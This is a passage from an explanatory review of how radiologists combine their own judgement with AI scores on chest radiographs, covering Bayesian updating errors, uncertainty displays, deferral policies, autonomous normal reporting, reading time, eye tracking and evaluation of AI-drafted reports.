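The log-odds of a probability *p* are log[p/(1 − p)], and the AI log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of the ratio in Bayes' rule above. A radiologist who updates perfectly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and uses the ratio calculated among patients she has the same opinion about. The model allows for two kinds of mistake.

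*Automation neglect* means that *b* is smaller than *d*, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to her own. The researchers call the opposite *automation bias*, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning because it concerns only the two weights.

*Signal dependence neglect* means the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own. She uses the ratio calculated from all patients instead of from only those about whom she holds the same opinion.

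Suppose *d* is 1 and the radiologist's only mistake is automation neglect. She adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough. She may therefore miss a useful correction, but the AI never turns a good decision into a bad one. With signal dependence neglect, she may adjust her estimate in the wrong direction and do worse than she would without the AI. The harm from middling scores is therefore a reason to suspect signal dependence neglect.

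The researchers estimated the correct ratio by training a separate statistical model to predict the panel's answer from the AI's scores and the radiologist's unaided probabilities. They then compared three versions of the updating model. A version with a larger misfit describes the radiologists' answers less well.

| Version | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists ignore the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
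| They allow for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| They allow for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fits best by a wide margin, and in it they also underweight the AI.

Take the earlier example, with a base rate of 20%, an own opinion of 10% and an AI score of 40%. The radiologist's own log-odds are log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. The AI's log-likelihood ratio, if she ignores the overlap, is log(0.4/0.6) − log(0.2/0.8) = 0.98. So

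log-odds with AI = 0.26 × 0.98 + 0.88 × (−2.20) = −1.68,

which is a probability of about 16%. The AI's evidence accounts for only part of the change. Because *d* is below 1, her own opinion shrinks towards 50%, which alone takes her from 10% to about 13%. The AI's score takes her the rest of the way.

She would report 16% in all three rows of the earlier table. If the AI's evidence is independent, 16% is too low, and the correct answer is 23%. If the AI adds nothing new, 16% is too high. If a score near 40% is typical of scars, she should have lowered her estimate to 5% instead of raising it.

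The researchers estimate that the two ratios pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of readings, so a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move the wrong way. In these readings, seeing the AI's score moved answers 4.2 points further from the panel's. In another 25.1%, the model predicted a move in the right direction that was not too large, and answers moved 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, it predicted a move in the right direction that might be too large, and answers moved 3.2 points further away. These results fit the theory well, but the groups depend partly on the unaided readings, so regression to the mean may exaggerate the differences between them.

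Radiologists lowered their probabilities, and improved, when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The researchers tested an extreme form of an alternative explanation, that fear of liability makes radiologists reluctant to lower a probability. In this form, the radiologist reports the higher of her own probability and the AI's, which can't account for the lowered probabilities or the improvement.

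### Doubts about the model

The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they neglect the AI. Radiologists' own probabilities may be badly calibrated, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after converting each unaided probability to the frequency with which the panel found disease. The model that ignores the overlap still fitted best. But the weight on the AI, *b*, rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own assessment, *d*, fell to 0.64, so the two were almost equal and there was hardly any automation neglect. The repeated analysis is also imperfect, because the researchers didn't convert the final probabilities in the same way.

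Whether a low *b* is a mistake is also debatable. A radiologist who can't tell how much the AI's evidence overlaps with hers may sensibly give all of it less weight. In the example, 16% lies between the correct answer if the AI's evidence is independent of hers and the correct answer if it adds nothing new.

A low *d* could also arise if radiologists report somewhat higher probabilities whenever the AI is on. The equation has no constant term to absorb such an increase, and most unaided probabilities are below 50%, so part of the increase may appear as a *d* below 1.

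The AI's scores may also have been poorly calibrated. In design 1, they averaged about 31%, while the panel found airspace opacity in about 16% of cases and an abnormality of the heart or central chest in about 13%. If that average covers these two findings, as seems likely, the displayed scores were roughly twice the rates the panel found. A radiologist who read a score of 30% as a 30% chance of disease would then raise her own estimate, even though the score was no evidence of disease. This would also cause harm at middling scores, even if she allowed perfectly for the overlap. The fifty examples that participants studied beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem unless they included the correct answers.

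Agarwal and colleagues allow for this explanation. They don't claim to know whether radiologists reason badly or just misunderstand what the AI's scores mean. If the scores are misleading, a hospital could fix them by recalibrating the software, but radiologists who ignore the overlap would need training or a different display.

Agarwal and colleagues chose their two main findings in advance but did not plan the estimation and testing of the updating model. The 2025 version of their article was a working paper without peer review. The model describes average behaviour, but about 48% of the radiologists improved with AI on the two main findings, so many didn't share the average reader's difficulties.

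The AI was also an old model that drew no boxes. Without a box, a radiologist can't tell from a percentage whether the AI has reacted to the patch she has already considered or to something she overlooked, so she can't judge how much its evidence overlaps with her own. The radiologists also had to give a probability for each finding instead of dictating a report, which may have led them to pay more attention to the AI's percentages than they would at work.

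Participants who had the clinical history but no AI disagreed with the panel on 19.4% of assessments of the two main findings, the same share as the radiologists who originally reported these images at Stanford. This comparison gives no evidence that participants were less skilled or less careful than radiologists at work, which reduces the worry about artificial conditions. It is rough, however, because software had to convert the original reports into labels.

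### The public dataset

The researchers released the readings as a dataset called Collab-CXR. Martin counts about 2.7 million assessments in the public file, most of them for findings without an AI score. He kept only the 227 radiologists' assessments of the 15 findings with AI scores, which left 314,400. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues write that the readings are available on the Open Science Framework and that the patient cases are available from Stanford under a data use agreement.

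Researchers can use the dataset to test new explanations without recruiting radiologists again. For example, they could recalibrate the AI's scores and check how much of the apparent signal dependence neglect remains. But the articles by Agarwal, Yu and Martin all use the same patients, AI model and panel, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments.

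### Direct tests of uncertainty displays

The experiment compared AI percentages with no AI at all, so it can't show whether a percentage works better than a plain label, a word or a warning. To test that, researchers would have to use the same AI and images and randomly vary only the display. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 do this in radiology, and the closest evidence comes mostly from other tasks.

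An uncertainty display would be most useful if ordinary AI output makes readers overconfident, and some evidence suggests it does. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of tooth decay on dental radiographs, AI support raised readers' confidence in both their right and their wrong answers. Students and general dentists became less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, while dental radiologists still distinguished them more clearly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that residents who reread mammograms with AI changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their classification in only 9.7%. Most of the changes in confidence were increases, but the study had no control group that reread the mammograms without AI.

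Experts may accept wrong AI predictions even when they see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells and saw a score with each AI prediction. They agreed with the AI in 12 of 30 responses to wrong predictions. Some of those wrong predictions had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. To tell whether the scores helped, we would need to know how often the experts agreed with wrong predictions without them.

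Readers may also notice that an estimate is doubtful and still follow it. In the breast imaging study *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents gave correct AI estimates a median confidence rating of 4 and wrong ones a median of 2, but they still chose the right next step less often when the estimates were wrong. Advanced residents were hardly affected (90.7% versus 89.3%), so it may take experience to act on such doubts.

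*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment in breast cancer care, is closer to a direct test because it examines the effect of showing the AI's confidence. But it counts participants as choosing the AI's diagnosis whenever they rate their agreement with it above neutral. This may overstate how often they followed the AI, because someone who mildly agrees with its diagnosis might still have chosen a different one.

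A simple warning might be easier to use than a number. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) tested this with chest radiographs, but the user was another AI system. The researchers ran a classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and treated large differences between its answers as a sign of uncertainty. When the AI user received this uncertainty as a yes-or-no warning, its confident misdiagnoses on unreliable findings fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Raw uncertainty scores brought no such benefit. Radiologists may respond differently, but the comparison would be easy to repeat with them.

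Radiology reports commonly use words such as "possible" or "likely", but readers may not use them consistently. *CheXthought* (2026) examined the written reasoning of people reading chest radiographs and compared it with the original reports. In 23.0% of cases, readers expressed confidence but disagreed with the report, and in 22.7% they hedged but agreed with it. Their wording therefore matched their agreement with the report slightly more than half the time. This doesn't prove that the wording was poor, because the original reports may be wrong and a careful reader may rightly hedge about a finding that is present. Still, an AI that shows "possible" would need to define the word, as Agarwal and colleagues did on their slider.

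An interval, such as "40%, range 10% to 75%", shows both the estimated chance that the patient has the disease and how uncertain that estimate is. The range may be wide because the image is unlike those used to train the AI. A radiologist who understands this should give the AI less weight, but she may instead become less confident in everything. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty, and their confidence was not significantly related to how well they performed. Earlier research found that such intervals raised confidence, so the effect may depend heavily on the task and the design.

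The software could also hide uncertain scores. This might help, since Agarwal and colleagues found that low scores helped radiologists and middling scores hurt them. But a radiologist who doesn't know the rule may take a missing score to mean that the AI found nothing, and one who does know it can infer that the score was neither low nor high. She may then search a difficult image more carefully, or raise her probability estimate as much as if she had seen the score. The experiment didn't test a rule that hid only uncertain scores, so its data can't show how radiologists would respond to one.

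## Deferral of cases to the AI or to the radiologist

If the software only hides its uncertain scores, radiologists still read every radiograph. They read fewer only if the AI alone decides the cases with more certain scores. A *delegation policy* can assign a case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with AI.

### Two thresholds on the AI's score

The simplest rule sets two thresholds on the AI's score. The AI reports the finding as absent if the score is below the lower threshold and present if it is above the upper one. A radiologist reads the radiographs in between. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 radiographs, with thresholds at 10% and 80%.

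| AI score | Radiographs | With pneumonia | AI's errors if it decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 600 | 12 | 12 |
| 10% to 80% | 300 | 90 | 75 |
| Over 80% | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The AI would make 97 errors if it decided every case. If a radiologist reads the middle group and makes 45 errors there, the total falls to 67, and she reads 300 images instead of 1,000. But if she makes 80 errors there, the total rises to 102, even though the hospital has paid for 300 readings. This can happen because the thresholds depend only on the AI's uncertainty, and images that are hard for the AI may also be hard for her.

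The rule also needs a score that separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A vision-language model's stated confidence may not do this. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open models whether slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold gave a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less, even when the researchers used the correct answers to search for one. With a limit of 10%, one model could decide 24.4% of the slices, and the others at most 2.5%.

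Results on healthy volunteers were very different, because a model that usually outputs "no" is usually correct for them. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on volunteers without deferring any cases, yet it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from patients. A hospital that tested a chest AI's thresholds mostly on healthy people could similarly underestimate how many abnormalities the AI misses.

### Learning where the radiologist errs

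*Learned deferral* also accounts for which cases the radiologist gets wrong. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described an influential early system, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). The AI tools in the study are now old, but CoDoC works with any AI that produces a score, and it leaves the AI itself unchanged. It learns from past cases that have the AI's score, the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis.

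Deferring a case changes the outcome only if the radiologist disagrees with the AI. Suppose the AI calls a case positive when its score *z* is above some cut-off. If the radiologist would say "no", deferring removes a false alarm when the patient is healthy and loses a correct detection when the patient is ill. CoDoC tries to maximise λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity, where λ says how much sensitivity matters. Above the cut-off, it should therefore defer at score *z* if

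(1 − λ) · P(z, radiologist says no | healthy) > λ · P(z, radiologist says no | diseased).

Below the cut-off, it should defer if

λ · P(z, radiologist says yes | diseased) > (1 − λ) · P(z, radiologist says yes | healthy).

Suppose that 5% of healthy people and 3% of diseased people have AI scores in a certain range above the cut-off and would get a "no" from the radiologist. Deferring the cases in that range to the radiologist raises specificity by 5 points and lowers sensitivity by 3 points. With λ at 0.5, deferral is worthwhile because the weighted gain (2.5) exceeds the weighted loss (1.5). With λ at 0.7, the loss (2.1) exceeds the gain (1.5), so the AI should keep those cases.

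These probabilities are hard to estimate because few past patients with the disease will have any particular score. Many pairs of thresholds may then fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, which yields a single pair. With plenty of data, smoothing gave nearly the same results as a direct search for the best thresholds. Smoothing did better on a set of mammograms with only 26 cancers to learn from.

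The chest radiograph test included 23,954 people who came to three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka between 2014 and 2016. The AI or a radiologist decided who should have a sputum test, and the test result was the reference standard. CoDoC was trained on half of the people and tested on the other half, with five commercial AI tools. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

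| AI tool | AI alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

Dvijotham and colleagues count the results for tools 1 to 3 as improvements. With these tools, radiologists would have read between a quarter and a third of the images. Sensitivity fell slightly with each tool, but by much less than the five points the researchers allowed. Raising the AI's own cut-off would also lower sensitivity somewhat and increase specificity, so the radiologists may not account for the whole gain.

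The researchers found no real improvement for the two most accurate tools, 4 and 5. To check whether a better deferral rule could have helped, they allowed up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and fitted them directly to the test patients, which should make any rule look better than it is. Even so, the result was barely better than the AI alone. A hospital with stored scores and readings could run the same check before it pays for deferral.

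### Putting a price on the radiologist's time

Agarwal and colleagues add the cost of the radiologist's time and the option of a radiologist with AI. For each AI score, their policy chooses the option with the lowest

m × (expected decision loss) + (cost of human time).

Here *m* is the dollar cost of a missed finding. The expected decision loss counts each missed finding as 1 and each false alarm as about 0.5. The researchers set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, roughly what they paid, whether or not the radiologist sees the AI's output. They set the cost of using the AI alone at zero.

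In this invented example, *m* is $500.

| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident AI score: expected loss | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| Confident AI score: total cost | **$10** | $25 | $22.50 |
| Uncertain AI score: expected loss | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Uncertain AI score: total cost | $100 | **$70** | $85 |

The AI should decide the confident case alone whatever *m* is, because it is cheaper and more accurate. The uncertain case should go to the radiologist alone, but only if *m* is above $125. Below that, her better decisions save less than the $10 her time costs. If radiologists learned to use the AI well enough to reduce the loss from 0.15 to 0.09, the radiologist with AI would cost $55 and become the best choice.

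Agarwal and colleagues applied the rule to the readings from their experiment, mainly for airspace opacity. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed finding costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases and should work without AI in most of those. Compared with radiologists reading everything unaided, the most accurate version of the policy would improve decisions and save $4.90 per patient.

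Few cases are best given to a radiologist with AI, because intermediate AI scores made radiologists' decisions worse. Low scores improved their decisions, but the AI alone did better still on those cases, and showing radiologists its output saved no time. This policy for assigning cases is based directly on the radiologists' measured decisions, so it doesn't depend on the disputed details of the researchers' model of how radiologists update their judgments.

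If radiologists correctly combined their own evidence with the AI's, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. Even then, the AI alone should decide 21% of cases when a missed finding costs $10,000, because the radiologist would reach the same decision and her time would be wasted. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model, in which a person who combines the information correctly always adds something to the AI. But if she ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's, a good enough AI makes better decisions without her. When the overlap is severe, the AI only has to be better than she is for this to happen.

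The saving of $4.90 is probably too optimistic for a real department, because the policy considers one finding at a time. If the AI has decided about opacity but a radiologist still has to check the image for a fracture, the radiologist saves little time. If the AI could decide each of four findings for half of all patients, independently of the other findings, only one patient in 16 would need no radiologist. It is also unclear who should decide cases with scores above 80%, because too few patients had such scores.

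### Deferral with guidance

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, use readings from the same experiment but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the radiologist with AI. They trained several models to choose between the AI, the radiologist, and the radiologist with AI for each image and finding. The best model was right on 97.5% of findings and sent 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologist alone on 91.9%, and the radiologist with AI on 92.3%. When the researchers removed the radiologist with AI from the options, the best score was only 92.0%.

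Different scoring could explain some of the disagreement, because this study counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed finding. Its "radiologist" is also an artificial reader, to which no hospital could send an image. The researchers created it by pooling answers from different radiologists, who had read different images.

The jump to 97.5% also needs an explanation, because one version of the model reached that score with only the name of the finding as input. That version must make the same choice for every image when asked about a given finding, for example by sending all questions about fractures to the radiologist with AI. It could gain more than five points this way only if the three options performed very differently on individual findings but happened to have almost the same average score. That is possible, but the result needs checking on new images before anyone relies on it.

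Sun and colleagues report similar gains on two larger collections of chest radiographs, with accuracies of 98.8% and 96.9%. Those collections contain no readings with AI assistance. The researchers simulated the AI and the assisted radiologist by changing correct answers to wrong ones at chosen rates, so these results provide little evidence about how radiologists use advice.

### What stored readings leave out

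The researchers in all of these studies used radiologists' stored readings to calculate what would have happened if the AI had decided some of the cases. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) also analysed past interactions between radiologists and AI. This approach requires no new readings and lets researchers compare many deferral rules on the same images, but it assumes that a radiologist would give a deferred image the same answer she gave when she read it among many ordinary ones.

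Real deferral changes which images the radiologist reads and may change how she reads them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an opacity, and the AI clears the 500 images with the lowest scores, including four that show an opacity. The radiologist then reads the other 500, 96 of which show an opacity, so the prevalence rises from 10% to 19%. If the AI also decides the 40 highest-scoring images, 36 of which show an opacity, the prevalence among the rest is 13%. Either way, the easy images are gone, and she may become more alert because disease is more common, or more tired because every image is difficult. In the experiment on expected prevalence described earlier, radiologists spent about twice as long on normal images when they expected more abnormal ones, so $10 may be too little for a deferred case.

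The radiologist may also know that the AI was unsure, which could lead her to search more carefully or feel less confident in what she sees. In the invented example, her expected loss on uncertain cases would have to rise from 0.12 to 0.18 before using the AI alone was equally good. A small change in her behaviour wouldn't reverse that decision, but it could easily reverse one where the expected losses are closer.

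There is some direct evidence that deferral changes people's answers, though not from radiologists reading chest radiographs. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used images from wildlife conservation or similar data and varied what people were told about deferred cases. People's accuracy depended significantly on whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew the AI had deferred.

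*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to AI predictions with or without deferral as they made decisions about written patient cases. Withholding predictions partly reversed the harm that inaccurate predictions did to their treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, perhaps because they took the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. A calculation from stored readings would have missed this effect.

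To test deferral properly, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to four groups and compare their accuracy on the same deferred images.

| Group | Images they read | What they learn about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | All images, deferred and not | Nothing |
| B | Deferred images only | Nothing |
| C | Deferred images only | The AI was unsure and withheld its answer |
| D | Deferred images only | The AI was unsure, and its score |

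The difference between groups A and B is the effect of the changed mix of cases, and the difference between B and C is the effect of knowing the AI was unsure. Comparing C with D would show whether an uncertain score does more harm than no score. Stored readings resemble group A, so the gap between A and C measures how misleading they are. If the AI defers 30% of images, group A has to read more than three times as many images as the other groups, which makes the experiment expensive. No published study of chest radiographs seems to have run this experiment.

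### Separate roles for the AI and the radiologist

In 2025, Rajpurkar, a co-author of the Agarwal experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a broader case for dividing the work in an editorial in *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements they propose:

- The AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
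- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then writes the report or suggests follow-up.
- The AI decides some cases, the radiologist decides others, and they share the rest.

A hospital could switch between these arrangements. For example, a trauma centre might let the AI go first on chest radiographs at night and have the doctor go first when residents are learning. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes the main argument, that merging the work of the AI and the radiologist into one process can lead to automation neglect and automation bias. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposed in a later talk that the AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, getting AI advice only when they are unsure.

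The evidence against AI assistance includes the 2026 Munich study as well as CheXpert. Four commercial tools in the Munich study did not consistently improve radiologists' accuracy. But in the Seoul screening trial, radiologists detected a larger number of important nodules when they could see the AI's output, so assistance can work. It may be too early to give up on assistance, since better displays or training might make it improve accuracy more consistently.

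Separation also removes a safeguard, because the radiologist can't catch the AI's mistakes on cases it decides alone, and the AI can't flag a nodule the radiologist missed on cases she reads alone. The radiologist's reading can still depend on the AI even when their tasks are separate. When an AI summary leaves out a patient's earlier cancer, for example, the radiologist may misread the image even if she never saw an AI diagnosis.

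*Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 article, argues that medicine needs AI teammates instead of AI doctors. But some of the research it cites counts against this, because experts gave up correct judgements when the AI disagreed. That is a reason not to show them the AI's answer.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, favours continued supervision by radiologists because the AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or triage tool. However, 18 of its 21 studies were retrospective, only one was a randomised trial, and none measured whether patients did better. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes in working hospitals before anyone adopts their scheme widely.

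### Normal radiographs that no radiologist reads

The most practical way to divide cases is to let the AI report normal chest radiographs by itself. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues for this in the United Kingdom, where many hospitals report images late because they have too few radiologists. Chest radiographs are the most common imaging test, so radiologists would save a lot of work if they didn't have to report the normal ones.

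*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a rapid review, estimates that AI could handle an average of 42.3% of radiographs alone. The share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, mostly because some used ordinary patients and others used groups with unusually high rates of disease. In a study of more than half a million real examinations, it was 54.8%. Average sensitivity for abnormal images was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%).

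Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 radiographs are abnormal (an invented figure) and the AI clears 54.8% of the total. At a sensitivity of 97.8%, it wrongly clears 66 abnormal images, or 1.2% of the 5,480 it clears, and radiologists still have to read about 1,600 normal images that it did not clear. At a sensitivity of 94.8%, it wrongly clears 156 abnormal images.

The review compares the AI's sensitivity with figures of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists. This comparison favors the AI but doesn't show that it is safer, because the radiologists' figures come from other studies and vary with the disease and the reader's experience. The AI can also reach a high sensitivity by sending every doubtful image to a radiologist. In a fair comparison, radiologists would read the images that the AI cleared, and the study would count how many of the AI's 66 mistakes they caught.

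It also matters which abnormalities the AI misses, because missing six early cancers would do more harm than missing 66 old scars. The systematic review warns that the AI is less sensitive to subtle abnormalities, and that a high share of correct "normal" results may mostly reflect how rare disease is. If 2% of patients have an abnormality, about 98% of images cleared at random would be normal. The review therefore advises against using a negative AI result alone to rule out an important finding.

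The UK article raises further objections. Doctors don't agree on what "normal" means, for instance when an elderly patient has harmless age-related changes. An AI that works in one population may fail in another. UK rules on medical radiation and data protection also apply, and there is no clear framework for deciding who is responsible when the AI misses something. In the United States, as described earlier, neither existing device class covers such software.

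Monitoring is also harder, because the hospital learns about a missed cancer only if the patient comes back ill once radiologists stop reading the images the AI clears. Radiologists could check a random sample of these images, but the sample would have to be large to catch rare errors. If one in every 1,000 cleared images shows a missed cancer, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of including none of them.

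## Reading time, eye movements and AI draft reports

Hospitals want AI to save radiologists time, whether it decides some cases alone or assists with all of them. But a radiologist may read faster because the AI reduces unnecessary work or because she checks less carefully, and reading time alone isn't enough to determine which.

### What the timer includes

Studies usually measure reading time with a screen timer, which starts when the image opens and stops when the radiologist submits an answer or finishes the report. The timer is objective, but it also counts interruptions such as phone calls. Researchers can instead exclude periods without mouse or keyboard activity, but then a radiologist who studies a faint spot for ten seconds without touching the mouse is counted as idle, even though this may be the hardest part of her work.

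Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, timed each report from the first keystroke to the last, which leaves out any time spent looking at the image before typing. Their AI tool also showed a list of findings to correct before typing began, so the measured time may have excluded some of the extra work the tool created.

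Researchers can also ask radiologists how long their readings took. People tend to round such estimates, and a radiologist who likes the tool may remember the work as quicker than it was.

A few very long readings can distort the average. Suppose a radiologist reads nine images in 20 seconds each without AI, then spends 200 seconds on a tenth because a colleague interrupts her. With AI, she spends 25 seconds on each of the ten. Her average falls from 38 seconds to 25, even though she was slower with AI on nine of the ten images. The median, or middle value, rises from 20 seconds to 25.

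The mean is sometimes a better measure than the median, because a department's staffing depends on total time, and a difficult image that takes 200 seconds to read is part of the workload. Researchers should report both and decide in advance how to handle interruptions. They can also analyse the logarithm of the time, which reduces the influence of the longest readings and lets them express the AI's effect as a percentage.

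### Faster readings and missed disease

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest radiographs in which the average reading time fell from 14.8 seconds without AI to 13.3 with it. Reading time fell only on images where the AI found nothing (from 13.1 seconds to 10.8) and hardly changed on images with AI findings (18.4 and 18.6 seconds).

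This is efficient if the AI rarely misses disease, but when it does, the radiologist is the only safeguard. In the earlier example with 0.6% prevalence, the AI missed 12 diseased patients out of 10,000. Suppose a radiologist would catch six of them at her usual pace but only four when reading faster. Saving 1.5 seconds per image would then save the department about four hours, but two more patients would miss a timely diagnosis. Few reader studies are large enough to detect such a loss, so a finding of "faster with no significant change in accuracy" usually doesn't rule it out.

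### Recording where radiologists look

An eye tracker usually shines infrared light at the eyes and films the reflections to estimate where on the screen a person is looking. The eyes move in quick jumps and take in detail during the pauses between them. These pauses, called *fixations*, typically last a fraction of a second.

Researchers use the eye-tracking recording to calculate how soon a radiologist first looks at a lesion (the abnormal area), how long she looks at it, and how much of the lung she views. This helps distinguish nodules she overlooked while searching from those she saw and dismissed. The recording can't prove either, because people can look straight at something without noticing it, or notice it from the corner of the eye.

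Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used eye tracking to study the effects of AI-style boxes on chest radiographs. Three radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 180 images. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate an AI with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Of the 120 images with a nodule or mass, 96 had a correct box, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box only in the wrong place. Of the 60 images without one, 48 had no box and 12 had a false box, for instance on a nipple shadow.

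The radiologists knew the boxes' error rates. They also knew about the eye tracker, but not its purpose. They read all the images with the boxes on screen from the start, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The main analysis covers only the images with correct boxes and excludes readings for which the tracker captured half or less of the gaze. The table gives each reader's median without boxes and then with them.

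| Measure | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Average change with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time (seconds) | 10.2 → 14.6 | 4.4 → 5.2 | 8.6 → 13.2 | +4.9 |
| Time to first look at the lesion (seconds) | 1.9 → 1.0 | 2.7 → 1.8 | 1.4 → 0.7 | −1.3 |
| Time looking at the lesion (seconds) | 1.2 → 2.2 | 0.4 → 1.1 | 1.3 → 3.3 | +1.3 |
| Length of gaze path (pixels) | 5,706 → 8,459 | 2,308 → 2,764 | 4,782 → 8,383 | +2,076 |
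| Share of lung viewed | 68.0% → 85.5% | 46.8% → 52.9% | 62.4% → 73.9% | +10.5 points |

With boxes, the radiologists found the lesion sooner but took longer overall, and they kept reading the image after looking at the box. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists with AI also looked longer at lesions but viewed less of the breast.

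The average increase of 4.9 seconds is larger than the difference between the medians for any of the three readers (4.4, 0.8 and 4.6 seconds), probably because a few long readings raised the average. Dividing path length by reading time shows that each reader's gaze covered a similar distance per second with and without boxes, so the gaze path grew mainly because reading took longer.

### What three readers and a fixed order leave open

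The session with boxes came first, so the radiologists may have been slower partly because the task and equipment were new to them. Readers 1 and 2 apparently also took longer in the first session on images whose lesion had no box (medians of 21.4 against 13.4 seconds, and 11.7 against 5.0). These medians come from ten and eight images, and the comparison treats the session labels in an appendix as swapped because they otherwise contradict the main table. Lack of practice could explain the longer times, but a missing box might also have prompted a longer search.

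The finding that radiologists first looked at the lesion sooner with the boxes is more convincing, because they had the boxes in the first session, and practice and memory should have helped them find lesions faster in the second.

The fixed order may also have affected accuracy. On images with correct boxes, accuracy was 13.5 to 21.9 points higher than in the session without them. But on healthy images without any box, Reader 1's accuracy rose from 72.9% in the first session to 93.8% in the second, and Reader 3's rose from 87.5% to 95.8%. False boxes can't explain the errors on these images. Both readers may have been more inclined to report nodules in the first session, which would also explain some of their gain on the boxed images.

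Reader 2 seems to have relied heavily on the boxes. On the 12 lesions without a box, this reader's accuracy was 66.7% without AI and 16.7% with it. On the 12 healthy images with a false box, it was 58.3% without AI and 16.7% with it. With the boxes, Reader 2 had a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 81.7%, almost exactly the rates the researchers had built into them. Reader 2 was also the fastest and viewed the least lung. Perhaps eye tracking could identify radiologists who check too little, but this would require a gaze analysis of the images with wrong or missing boxes, and far more than three readers.

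The statistical model allowed readers to differ in their usual speed but not in how the boxes affected them. The confidence interval for the extra time, 3.3 to 6.5 seconds, is therefore probably too narrow for conclusions about other radiologists.

### What to measure when AI drafts the report

A radiologist who receives a draft report checks and corrects text instead of writing it. Researchers studying this work need to measure several outcomes, because any one alone can be misleading.

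| Outcome | How researchers measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Words changed, added or deleted, as a share of the draft | Few edits may mean a good draft or a careless check |
| Clinically significant errors left in | Reviewers compare the final report with the image | Reviewers may disagree about which errors matter |
| Acceptability | Reviewers who don't know the report's origin say whether they would accept it | A well-written report may omit a finding |
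| Time to sign | A timer runs from opening the image to signing the report | Signing without checking is fastest |

Clinical significance is a matter of judgement. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in chest and abdominal reports, all intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists who didn't know which errors were planted judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant.

Reviewers in many studies rate unedited drafts. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed reports for 600 chest radiographs without knowing whether a radiologist or the AI model MAIRA-X had written them. Three radiologists rated each report.

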